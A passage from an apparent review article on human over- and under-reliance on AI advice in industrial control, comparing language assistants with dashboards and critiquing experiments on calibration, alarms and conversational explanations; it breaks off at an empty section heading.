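### Showing confidence and reliability

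Operators could use confidence figures to decide which suggestions to check, but only if the figures are calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 diagnoses marked 0.90 are correct. A classifier can be well calibrated in normal running and badly overconfident in conditions missing from its training data. Suppose an operator follows the sensible rule of accepting anything marked 0.90 or higher and checking the rest. If only 60 of every 100 diagnoses marked 0.90 are correct during a start-up, the operator will accept 40 wrong ones.

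An overall accuracy figure is even less useful, because it doesn't change from case to case. The 96% figure in the heart-sound experiment described the AI's performance in earlier tests and did not reflect that the AI was now failing.

A display can warn that the automation is approaching its limits. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested such a warning with 40 ordinary drivers in a simulated, partly automated car. Over three weeks, some drove with a basic display and others with one that combined the warning with sounds and steering-wheel vibrations. The second group learned more about when the automation would hand back control, but they did not necessarily drive better when it did. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the sounds and vibrations. A figure is quick to read, but every extra indicator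 competes for attention, and knowing that a system may fail doesn't tell an operator what to do next.

### Asking for a judgement first

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people resist wrong advice better when they have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Committing first helped in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, but not in the heart-sound experiment. The type of evidence may be one reason. A teacher can reread a description of a classroom and point to what contradicts the advice, whereas someone unsure about a faint heart murmur has little evidence to support their own answer when the AI gives a different one.

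An operator is more likely to benefit if the first judgement includes a reason, such as "flow fell before temperature rose", because the operator can then check whether the advice explains it. Neither experiment tested this suggestion. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that making a first judgement takes time, but add that the practice may help people keep their skills. It would suit a slow diagnosis much better than responding to several alarms within a minute.

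### Delaying the advice

An interface can also make people wait for the advice or the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used delays and similar ways of making people think first. These measures reduced over-reliance but also made people follow correct advice less often. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

If the system is usually right, operators who reject even a little more of its correct advice can cancel the benefit of accepting less of its wrong advice. Suppose the system is right on 90 of 100 alerts, each with two possible answers. Without a delay, the operator accepts 85 correct suggestions and 6 wrong ones, so 89 decisions are right. With a delay, the operator accepts 80 correct suggestions and 3 wrong ones, which halves over-reliance but leaves only 87 decisions right.

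The lost time can be more serious. A 30-second wait on each of ten alarms would use five of the eight minutes available to save the reactor. Delays make more sense for planning, or for decisions where wrongly accepting advice once does far more damage than wrongly rejecting it several times.

### Making advice quick to check

Making advice easier to check avoids that trade-off in principle, because it helps people confirm good advice as well as reject bad advice. The maze experiments are the best evidence for this approach, but they also show that easier explanations can help only if the task is hard enough for people to want them.

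Operators can make this kind of quick check when the interface shows the downstream flow beside a valve's indicated position, or when it shows the solution-space diagram. Longer explanations may make checking harder. *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* reports that explanations helped people follow a system's reasoning but also made the task more complex.

A quick check fails if it relies on the same data as the advice. If a broken thermometer caused the wrong diagnosis, a trend chart from that thermometer will seem to confirm it.

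### Training people on failures

Training lets operators put in the effort when no alarm is sounding. It can also help them focus their checks where errors are likely. In the invented example, a check is worth 1 unit in normal running, when 2% of suggestions are wrong. If 40% are wrong during start-up, a check is worth 20 units then, but only an operator who has learned that the suggestions are less reliable during start-up will know to make it.

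*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) found that people did better when they received explanations of the AI's weaknesses. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues included advance training on automation failures, so the lumberjack effect may be smaller among operators with such training.

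Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or unreliable feedback makes it harder to learn from failures. A simulator can show operators the right answer immediately, whereas in a live plant they may wait hours for it. But trainers can only rehearse the failures they have thought of, and they may make operators too suspicious of the system if they show far more errors than it makes in service.

### Rejecting good advice

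People can be too sceptical of a reliable system even without such training. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments. In one, 274 people estimated how reactive containers were in a simulated chemical plant, with advice from an AI, an ordinary decision-support system or a supposed human expert. Half of them saw one obviously wrong recommendation, and the others saw none. Participants rated the advice as about 75% reliable on average, although it was right at least 90% of the time. They trusted it less after seeing the error. In a similar experiment on loans, those who had seen an error also followed the recommendations less closely.

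Participants in the heart-sound experiment also under-relied on the AI. In the first block, they would have been 90% accurate if they had accepted every suggestion, but they averaged 81%, so they must have rejected more correct suggestions than wrong ones.

Letting people adjust a recommendation may make them more willing to use it. *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* reports three experiments in which this raised both trust and compliance. It could help operators who rely too little on AI advice, but each adjustment could also make a sound setting worse.

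### False alarms

Ignoring alarms can be reasonable when a system raises too many false ones. Suppose a monitor checks a plant 10,000 times and a fault is present during 100 of those checks. The monitor detects 95% of the faults and sounds a false alarm on 5% of the other checks. It therefore raises 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are real. If operators were told to trust this system more, most of the additional alarms they responded to would be false.

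Designers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more faults. If it detects 80% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of the checks where there is no fault, 45% of its alarms are real, but it misses 20 of every 100 faults instead of 5.

A second measurement can help more. If the original monitor sounds only when two equally accurate sensors agree, and their errors are independent, it produces about 90 real alarms and 25 false ones. That makes 78% of alarms real, but it also misses about five more faults. The calculation fails if both sensors share a power supply or sit in the same blocked pipe, because they then tend to be wrong at the same time.

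## Language assistants compared with dashboards

An operator who doubts an alarm can check it against a second sensor. On a dashboard, the operator has to find both readings and compare them. With a language assistant, the operator can type "Does the other flow meter agree?" and read the reply. This may take less effort, but the operator then depends on the assistant to understand the question, look up the right data and report it correctly.

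### From a question to an answer

A language model has no built-in access to a plant's current readings, so designers connect it to the data through functions, small programs that fetch or calculate values. When an operator asks how the cooling flow has changed since the shift began, the model identifies the flow meter and the shift's start time, then calls a function with the meter's name and the start and current times. The function returns the readings, and the model writes a sentence such as "Cooling flow has fallen from 5.0 to 3.1 since 06:00."

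Language assistants have difficulty interpreting questions from plant staff because plants have their own vocabulary. *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built for the Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation. Staff there talk of "meggering" a motor, which means testing its insulation, and use acronyms with several meanings. Defining terms in the model's instructions helps, but too many definitions distract the model.

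*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant used at two gas power plants to trace which conditions in the control software could have caused a shutdown. In one turbine's software, a single block name appears in more than 150 places. When a name is ambiguous, the assistant lists the possible matches and asks which one the user means.

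The model can also choose the wrong function. In an example from de Costa and colleagues, someone asks how many work orders there are for a piece of equipment, and the model searches the equipment records instead of the work orders. The search finds nothing, so the model tries again. A wrong function that returned plausible numbers would be harder to notice. Some questions also need several functions in sequence, which this version could not handle. For example, to find out how many spare bearings are in stock for a machine, the assistant would first have to look up the part number.

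Designers can instead let the model write its own database queries. This lets it answer more questions, but few users can tell whether a query is correct. De Costa and colleagues compared this approach with functions that experts had checked, using GPT-4o for both. Subject experts rated the answers from the checked functions clearly higher for correctness. Automated scores for how faithfully the answers reflected the retrieved data were almost identical (4.40 and 4.36). This is because an assistant that failed to find the data could still score well by admitting it, so faithfulness alone doesn't show that an assistant is useful.

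Fu and Gabriel restrict the model further. Their assistant recognises eight kinds of question, runs a fixed search for each and declines the rest. An earlier version let the model plan its own searches. In a test with 40 questions, the fixed searches cut the median response time to about a third of the earlier version's and retrieved the same evidence every time. They also stop at set limits, such as 150 items, and record when they reach one. Without that warning, an operator could mistake a partial list of causes for a complete one.

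Even with the right data, the model can write a wrong sentence, for example by leaving out a gap in the readings or adding a cause that the data doesn't support. Fu and Gabriel's assistant displays the retrieved evidence separately from the text, and the model cannot alter that evidence. The evidence shows which conditions could have caused a shutdown, but an engineer also needs the readings from the time of the shutdown to find out which one did.

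Small error rates compound across interpretation, retrieval and writing. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently and with no second attempt, an answer is right 0.95³ = 86% of the time. If a comparison needs three answers, all three are right only 0.95⁹ = 63% of the time. The 95% rate is invented, but the calculation shows why an assistant that handles single questions well may still be a poor basis for a decision that depends on several answers.

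### Matching the display to the task

A dashboard keeps many values in fixed places, so an operator can compare two machines at a glance and may notice a problem they would not have thought to ask about. The drawback is that the operator has to search for the values, especially when they are on different pages. A chat window gives the answer without the search, but each new answer pushes the earlier ones up the screen.

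Cognitive fit theory, which the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, holds that people solve problems best when the form of the information matches the task. TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory* explains that a good match spares people from converting the information into another form before using it. *Decision making with visualizations* (Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues, 2018) reproduces materials from an early test of the theory, which showed a year of bank deposits and withdrawals as either a graph or a table. The graph makes it easy to see when withdrawals began to catch up with deposits, while the table makes it easy to read the exact deposit for May.

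Later experiments extended the idea to other displays. In *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, people decided faster and more accurately with maps than with tables when the task depended on which areas were next to each other. Speier and Morris compared a text-based database interface with a visual one and found that the text interface worked better for some tasks that needed a precise answer, while the visual one suited tasks where an approximate answer was enough. In their later experiment, people were more accurate with the text interface on simple tasks and with the visual one on complex tasks.

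A language assistant complicates the theory because it can do part of the task as well as present the data. When a user asks which day had the highest energy use, the assistant names the day, so the user doesn't have to compare figures. The form of the information should matter more when the assistant can't complete the task and the user has to combine several answers.

### An experiment with 134 managers

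Figliè and colleagues provide the most direct test of a language assistant against a dashboard for industrial data. They recruited 134 managers online, mostly from manufacturing, and gave 64 of them an assistant and 70 a dashboard. The assistant used GPT-4o with functions that could read the data but not change it. Both interfaces drew on the same year of simulated factory data, and everyone did three tasks in the same order:

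- **Energy:** find the day in May when the factory consumed the most.
- **Power-down:** choose the cutting machine that would benefit most from switching off automatically when idle, and a second choice.
- **Crews:** assign maintenance, process and quality crews to three machines, no two of them from the same family.

The researchers scored each task's complexity by counting the pieces of information each step required and adding two points for every link between steps. The crew task requires 19 pieces of information and has six links, so its score is 19 + 2 × 6 = 31.

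| Measure | Interface | Energy | Power-down | Crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Both | 3 | 9 | 31 |
| Accuracy (0–1) | Assistant | 0.933 | 0.866 | 0.470 |
| | Dashboard | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.502 |
| Time (seconds) | Assistant | 81 | 209 | 380 |
| | Dashboard | 118 | 181 | 339 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | Assistant | 14 | 23 | 40 |
| | Dashboard | 34 | 34 | 51 |
| Workload gap (model's scale) | Dashboard minus assistant | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

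The workload averages are calculated from overall and subgroup figures in the paper's appendices. The last row comes from the paper's main analysis, which treats each rating as an imprecise measure of an underlying (latent) workload that can't be observed directly. The gaps are in units of that latent scale, not NASA-TLX points.

**Workload.** Managers with the assistant reported a lower workload in all three tasks. Figliè and colleagues contrast this with a pre-ChatGPT experiment by Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres (2022), in which a chatbot led to a higher workload than menus. They also write that the assistant's advantage "disappeared" as tasks became more complex, but their results don't support this. The workload gap in the crew task was still 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.26).

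It is also doubtful that complexity caused the gap to shrink. Almost all the change came between the first two tasks, when the gap fell from about 20 NASA-TLX points to 11. Dashboard users reported the same workload in both, even though the second, the power-down task, was three times as complex. They may have spent much of the first task learning to use the dashboard, a possibility Figliè and colleagues also raise. Complexity then more than tripled again, but the gap stayed at about 11 points, and the small change on the model's scale was not significant (p = 0.577).

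Across all tasks, accuracy was 0.756 with the assistant and 0.730 with the dashboard, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.188). In the energy task, accuracy was 0.077 higher with the assistant (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.134). This interval contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that no single task showed a reliable difference. Relative to the dashboard, the assistant did significantly worse in the crew task than in the energy task (p = 0.029). The dashboard led in the crew task, but its lead was well within chance, so the experiment doesn't show that dashboards are more accurate for complex decisions.

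Managers finished the energy task 37 seconds faster with the assistant than with the dashboard. They were 28 and 41 seconds slower with it in the other two tasks, but neither of these differences was statistically significant. Some of the assistant's speed came from copying and pasting. The 29 managers who pasted in some or all of a task's wording averaged 191 seconds per task, compared with 250 for the other 35. The two groups had similar accuracy and workload, but they may have differed in other ways because managers chose whether to paste. Pasting is also possible only when someone has already written the question down.

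These results fit the simplest version of cognitive fit theory poorly. Finding the highest day is a visual comparison that should suit a chart, but people did better with the assistant. The other two tasks required more analysis of exact values, which should suit text, but the assistant had no reliable advantage in accuracy or time. Figliè and colleagues suggest that the effort of using the dashboard outweighed any benefit of the chart in the easy task, and that complex analysis makes people rely more on what they can see. This is plausible, but if the theory can explain either result, it needs to be tested on a prediction made in advance.

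### Willingness to rely on the answers

After each task, the managers rated how likely they would be to make a decision based only on the interface's information. The ratings did not differ significantly between the assistant and the dashboard (p = 0.438), nor did ratings of whether they would act after asking a colleague (p = 0.378). The managers were more willing to act on the assistant's information than on the dashboard's if they could first check it with another analytical tool (p = 0.009).

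This suggests that people value an independent check more when they use an assistant, but the finding comes from one of three questions in a new, unvalidated questionnaire, and the question measures intention rather than behavior. The experiment did not include deliberately wrong answers from the assistant or record what managers would have decided without it, so it can't show whether managers over-relied on the assistant.

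Figliè and colleagues also do not report how accurate the assistant was on its own, so it is unclear whether the managers improved on its answers, passed them on unchanged or made them worse.

### Who benefits more from an assistant

An assistant might help most when people find charts and tables difficult. Figliè and colleagues expected the dashboard to put managers with lower data literacy, the ability to understand and use data, at a greater disadvantage. To test this, they measured participants' data literacy with a 12-item questionnaire before the tasks.

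The low data literacy group was 0.124 more accurate with the assistant than with the dashboard (p = 0.009), and the other groups showed no reliable difference. This doesn't establish that data literacy matters, because the planned comparisons between the high and low groups found no significant difference in the assistant's effect on accuracy (p = 0.106), workload or time. Managers also rated their own skills in the questionnaire, and people who are bad at reading charts may not know it. A short test of chart reading and a test of how well people phrase questions for an assistant would be more informative.

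### What the experiment leaves open

All participants started with the easiest task, so complexity increased along with practice and fatigue. Figliè and colleagues kept this order because the later tasks built on the earlier ones. A future trial could let people practise until their speed levels off, or give separate groups tasks of different complexity. That would show whether the assistant had an early advantage because the questions were simple or because it was easier to start using.

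Control room operators use the same displays for years, so the effects of practice matter. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking questions in ordinary language could become less appealing as people became skilled with a graphical interface. An experiment lasting under half an hour mostly shows how people respond before they develop that skill.

The data were also frozen at 11:00 on 5 November 2025, so no alarms arrived while the managers worked and they did not have to watch for new problems. Helping people watch for new problems is one of a dashboard's main purposes. Each task gave the managers the question, and the crew task listed the measurements to check, whereas an operator in an upset often has to work out what to ask.

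The participants were managers, not control room operators. Of the 234 who entered the main study, 134 remained in the analysis, and the rest left or were excluded. Some were excluded after the researchers had assigned them to an interface, so the two groups may have become less comparable.

Accuracy is also not clear-cut, because only the energy task had a single definite answer. For the crew task, the researchers combined several measurements using weights they chose and did not show participants. Downtime, for example, counted for more than alarms. A manager with different but sensible priorities would have lost marks, so the low scores on this task don't necessarily mean that half the decisions were bad.

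One of the researchers holds a senior role at Zerynth, an industrial analytics company that provided computing resources and whose platform influenced the dashboard's design. The researchers also developed the assistant. They state that the company had no role in the analysis, but a test by people with no stake in either interface would be useful.

### What a better model could change

Newer models are more capable than GPT-4o and would probably make the most difference in the crew task. A stronger model could retrieve all the measurements for every machine, rule out combinations from the same family and propose three assignments in one reply. That could cut the time and the workload. Accuracy might improve less, because the model wouldn't have the researchers' weights either.

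Fu and Gabriel explain that plant networks often prohibit sending live data over the public internet, so the assistant has to run on limited local hardware. Better models therefore won't reach every plant immediately. Their fixed searches reduce the model's work enough for a local model to run on a single server.

Other limits come from reading answers one at a time. Suppose an operator asks for five measurements on each of three machines, one machine per question. To compare the machines, the operator has to remember 15 values or scroll back through the chat. A better model could put all 15 in a table, but that table would be a small dashboard inside the chat window. Even a better model also can't draw an operator's attention to a reading that the operator doesn't ask about and the model doesn't include, whereas a dashboard might already show it.

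Figliè and colleagues did not isolate this effect, so it is a likely but unproven explanation for the assistant's weaker results on complex tasks. A direct test would give two groups the same model and keep earlier answers visible for only one. If that group did better on complex tasks, it would suggest that layout affects performance even when the model is the same.

People would have less reason to check a more accurate assistant's answers, as with any system that has a good record, so they might miss more of the errors that remain.

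### What users said in an earlier study

*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that preceded the one with managers. The participants were 20 people at universities in Italy and Britain, 18 of whom had a computer science background. Each did one simple and one harder task on each interface. The assistant again used GPT-4o, and the dashboard was Zerynth's own platform.

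Workload was lower on average with the assistant in all four tasks, but the difference was significant only in the first. People were significantly faster with the assistant in two tasks and more accurate in one. With ten people per interface in each task, the study could easily have missed other differences.

One of the students' harder tasks was nearly the same as the managers' power-down task. The students took about half as long with the assistant as with the dashboard and were more accurate. The managers took about 15% longer with the assistant and were similarly accurate with both interfaces. The dashboards may explain the difference. The managers had a purpose-built dashboard with only the data and views that the tasks required, while the students used a commercial platform that may have been harder to navigate, which would make the assistant look better by comparison.

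The interviews support this explanation. One student zoomed in on a machine on the dashboard and couldn't find the way back. Others had to reopen and sort pages repeatedly or write values down to compare machines. By contrast, a student described the assistant as "one shot, in the sense that you ask, he answers", though an unclear question could lead to several rounds of rephrasing. Students also thought the assistant could help newcomers by explaining technical terms.

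The operators' main concern about the assistant was that they couldn't see where its answers came from. Some asked the same question again to see whether the answer changed. This can expose an unstable answer, but it won't reveal an error if the assistant misreads the question the same way both times. Checking the original readings is safer, and the dashboard let operators do that.

| When this matters most | Would choose the assistant | Would choose the dashboard | Either or both |
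|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| A direct answer | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Handling a complex task | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Confidence in the result | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Twelve students rated the assistant more useful than the dashboard, and only two rated it less useful. They could find the assistant useful and still want the dashboard when they needed to be sure. Computer science students probably know more than most people about how language models go wrong, so other users may be less cautious.

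### Combining chat with a persistent display

Some students wanted to use both interfaces together. They thought the dashboard was better for exploring when they didn't yet know what to ask, and the assistant was better once they had a specific question. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two so that the assistant answers a question and then opens the relevant dashboard view, and users can also ask the assistant about something they see on the dashboard.

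In the reactor example, an operator could select a falling flow reading and ask what else changed at the same time. The assistant would answer in a sentence and highlight the temperature and valve readings on the plant display. The operator could then check the answer without searching for the readings, which would stay visible while the operator asked something else.

*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested something close to a combined design, which neither experiment by Figliè and colleagues included. Its system, DOMSteer, gives help inside a visual tool instead of in a separate chat. People used it with DataVoyager, a tool for exploring data, and TensorFlow Playground, which demonstrates how neural networks learn. They took an average of 182 seconds per task with the built-in help and 242 seconds with a chat assistant. They were also more accurate with the built-in help in DataVoyager,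 but accuracy in TensorFlow Playground did not differ significantly.

An automated agent that operated the tools for people was even faster, but it was less accurate than the built-in help in DataVoyager. These results are encouraging evidence for putting help where people are already looking. However, the tasks involved learning and using software, not running a plant, and the built-in help guided people around the screen instead of advising them on decisions.

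A combined interface also gives operators more to watch. They may give up on the assistant if it seems to contradict the display, as some participants in the formaldehyde experiment gave up on the recommendation panel. The two could seem to disagree if the assistant reports an hourly average while the chart next to it shows the latest reading. Showing the sensor name, time range and calculation with each answer would let operators see why the numbers differ.

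## Explanations in conversation and on a dashboard

The managers in the factory experiment used a dashboard or a language assistant to find data. Operators can also use either one to find out why a decision-support system gave its advice. A dashboard might show a chart of the readings that contributed most to a diagnosis, while an assistant would answer "Why do you suspect the cooling?" in a sentence or two. If both use the same model and explanation software, any difference in operators' decisions should come from how the explanation is presented.

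One advantage of chat is that it can keep to the case the person asked about. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) had five people with healthcare backgrounds use a chat interface and a dashboard to examine a model that predicts heart disease. When asked to use the dashboard to find the measurement that contributed most to one patient's prediction, all five named the one that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed the two rankings in adjacent panels. On a similar question in the chat, four of the five answered correctly for the patient. But one participant thought the chat's language model had made the predictions, which actually came from a separate classifier. An operator who made that mistake might judge a diagnosis by how well the assistant writes. Five people are too few to show how common either mistake is.

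### Loan decisions with five kinds of support

The best evidence on reliance comes from He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI stands for explainable AI). They recruited 306 people online, most of whom had no background in machine learning. Each person judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's prediction, which was wrong for three of the ten. The five groups differed in what came with the prediction:

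- **No explanation:** only the prediction.
- **Dashboard:** tabs with SHAP scores, a counterfactual, partial dependence curves, a what-if tool and the model's path through a decision tree.
- **Button chat:** the same explanations, which people requested by choosing from fixed questions.
- **Evaluative chat:** the button chat, plus prompts to check the three features that the person had called most important in their first decision.
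- **Language-model chat:** an assistant based on GPT-4 that took typed questions, chose an explanation and described it in prose.

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Button chat | Evaluative chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Wrong predictions followed (of 3) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
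| RAIR (wrong first answers corrected) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR (right first answers kept) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The third row follows from the first two, because each decision had only two possible answers. All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. People with the dashboard followed about 6 of the 7 correct predictions, versus 5.3 in the group without explanations, but they also followed more of the wrong ones. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). Every group was less accurate than the AI, which scored 0.70.

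RSR was significantly lower with the language-model chat (0.11) than with the dashboard (0.29), which is the main evidence that a language assistant increases over-reliance. The AI made only three wrong predictions, so each person's RSR is based on at most three decisions. The difference is smaller than it looks, at about a quarter of a wrong prediction per person.

He and colleagues also added the language-model group as a follow-up to their preregistered experiment and recruited its 61 participants separately, so some of the difference could come from the people rather than the interface. The button chat, which was part of the original plan, did not differ significantly from the dashboard on RSR. Putting explanations into a conversation may do little harm if people choose from fixed questions.

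The results give little support for the claim in the paper's abstract that the conversational interface brought better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Neither people's ratings of their own understanding nor any of the three trust scores differed significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chats. People in these three groups did find the AI more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. Trust ratings in the language-model group were slightly, but not significantly, lower than in the other groups with explanations, so greater trust doesn't explain why this group accepted more wrong advice.

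### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave participants this false sense of understanding the AI, and that the language model's smoother answers strengthened it.

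Some of their results are consistent with this. People who felt the explanations had improved their understanding were less likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI was wrong (a correlation of −0.29). The language-model group also scored worst on a more objective test of understanding, which compared the three features people named as most important with the AI's SHAP ranking.

However, scores on that objective test had almost the same correlation with RSR (−0.30). If a false sense of understanding caused the over-reliance, people with more real understanding should have resisted wrong advice better, and they did not. The test may also be a poor measure of understanding, because someone who has decided to follow the AI may name the features it used.

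He and colleagues inferred the illusion from these patterns rather than measuring it directly. Researchers could test for it directly by asking people how well they understand the AI, then having them predict its answers in new cases. If the illusion is stronger with a language assistant, people who use one should overestimate their performance more than people who use a dashboard.

The chat records suggest another cause. Participants sometimes asked the language model for its opinion, for example whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If the assistant bases its reply on the AI's prediction, the person hears the same advice twice and may mistake the repetition for a second opinion. In the reactor example, an operator who doubts a diagnosis could ask the assistant whether the cooling has really failed and get the classifier's diagnosis again in different words.

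The language-model group also saw a different mix of explanations, although both groups had access to the same ones. Its members used partial dependence curves an average of 3.6 times, compared with 13.5 times in the button chat, and used SHAP, counterfactuals and the what-if tool more. The prose may therefore not be the only thing that affected their decisions.

It is also unclear whether people with the assistant put in less effort, since they took nearly twice as long as people with the dashboard. They must have spent some of that time typing questions and waiting for replies, and nobody knows how much of the rest they spent checking.

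### The drone study repeats the loan study's numbers

Nguyen and colleagues appear to confirm the loan result in their study of cyberattack alerts on drones. They divided 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning evenly between no explanation, a dashboard and a chat assistant based on Llama 3.1. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, six of which the detection system had got wrong. Accuracy was 0.62 with no explanation, 0.74 with the dashboard and 0.71 with the chat. RSR was 0.57 with no explanation, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chat.

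Even if taken at face value, these results don't show that chat is worse than a dashboard, because Nguyen and colleagues report no direct test of one against the other. Their tests compare all three groups at once, so a significant result could come entirely from the difference between having explanations and having none.

The test values are also too large. The study uses the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everyone's scores and calculates a value, H, that increases with the differences between the groups' ranks and with the number of people. For RSR, H is 38.26, but it should be roughly 10 given 57 people and the reported averages and spreads. Counting repeated decisions as separate people could produce such a value, and is the likely error in the refinery study, but the table suggests another cause here (standard deviations are in brackets).

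| Measure | Study | No explanation | Dashboard | Language-model chat | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSR | Loans | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.29 (0.44) | 0.11 (0.29) | 38.26 |
| | Drones | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.29 (0.44) | 0.11 (0.29) | 38.26 |
| Accuracy | Loans | 0.62 (0.13) | 0.65 (0.11) | 0.63 (0.10) | 9.09 |
| | Drones | 0.62 (0.13) | 0.74 (0.11) | 0.71 (0.10) | 9.09 |

The averages and standard deviations for agreement, switching and RAIR are also identical in the two papers, as are the H values. The RSR scores of the loan study's 306 participants should produce an H of about 38. Only two of the accuracy averages differ, yet the H value for accuracy is the same. That value was not significant in the loan study, which had five groups (p = 0.059), but is significant in the drone study, which had three (p = 0.011), because the same H gives a lower p-value when there are fewer groups.

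Two experiments with different people, tasks and numbers of decisions would not match like this by chance. Nguyen and colleagues neither explain the match nor cite the loan study. The match could be a mistake in preparing the table, and checking the original data would settle the question. Until that is done, the drone study's reliance figures should not count as independent evidence that chat increases over-reliance. Its accuracy figures are also doubtful, because the test reported with them seems to belong to other data.

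### Does fluent prose discourage checking?

Both papers suggest that people check less when an explanation reads well. Experiments that add written explanations to a prediction, with no conversation, test this idea more directly.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. One group saw nothing else, while the others also read an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

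The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Much of the increase appeared to come from cases where the AI was wrong, though Marusich and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

More persuasive writing did not increase reliance further. Reliance fell somewhat with the extreme style, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. They also took longest to decide with that style, even though the timer started only once they could see the whole text. So a plain explanation seems enough to make people follow an AI more often. People could see the facts throughout, so prose must be able to increase reliance without hiding the evidence.

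In a simulated clinical task, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that text explanations led clinicians to rely on the AI far too much, but could help when combined with a picture showing what the AI had used.

Explanations in ordinary language don't always make people measurably worse at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding them raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to distinguish no harm from a moderate loss.

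When prose does cause harm, it may be because it takes longer to check. In one of the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted more wrong suggestions with a written explanation than with a highlighted one. People can check highlighting against the maze at a glance, but they have to match written directions to it step by step. If the problem is that prose is hard to check, a shorter answer that points to the relevant reading should help more than a less confident tone.

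The mere presence of text may also reassure people. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human readers to judge forecasts of a household's energy use. Well-written explanations made the models more confident but no more accurate on any of five tasks. Text with no useful content also made them more confident. The explanations also seemed to make the models worse at spotting unreliable forecasts based on unusual inputs. Operators may react differently, so the study mainly shows that experiments with people should include a group that reads uninformative text.

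### Less evidence in view, missing uncertainty or a weak model

A chat window may also leave out readings that a dashboard would keep in view. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave everyone the same dashboard, which removed this difference. Their 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. Half could also question a language assistant, and the other half could read fixed questions and answers. Everyone practised on 16 cases with feedback, then predicted new ones without the assistant or the fixed answers.

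Both groups were more accurate than the model. The average error was 101 rentals for people who had used the assistant, 98 for the others and 121 for the model. The groups also scored similarly on questions about how the model worked (50% and 47% correct) and where it went wrong (34% and 31%). So conversation made no measurable difference when the evidence stayed in view.

Kruschel and colleagues write that a much larger sample would probably not change this result. That is too confident, because their figures are compatible with the assistant making people's average error anywhere from about 10 rentals smaller to 15 larger. Participants also used the help only modestly, and the final test measured what they had learned, not whether they accepted wrong answers during a conversation.

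Missing uncertainty cues could also matter. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a coherent account of an alert may make the alert's uncertainty less noticeable unless the interface shows it. If a classifier gives cooling failure a probability of 0.55, an assistant that writes "The falling flow indicates a cooling failure" omits the probability, which is the most useful part. None of these comparisons of chat with a dashboard tested whether adding the probability changes what people do.

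A weak language model could also mislead people by fetching or describing the wrong explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, but Barbu and colleagues tested six newer ones on 343 requests to their heart-disease assistant. The best handled 90% correctly, and the one in their user study handled 87%. When a request did not specify a patient, two of the models sometimes used patient 0 or 1 without indicating this. The equivalent in a plant would be explaining an alert with readings from the wrong pump.

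Stronger models should make fewer of these mistakes, but they won't remove the over-reliance that comes from accurate explanations of wrong advice. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and compared the text with GPT-4o's. They expected people to respond much as before, but did not test this with participants.

### Explanation formats inside a medical chat

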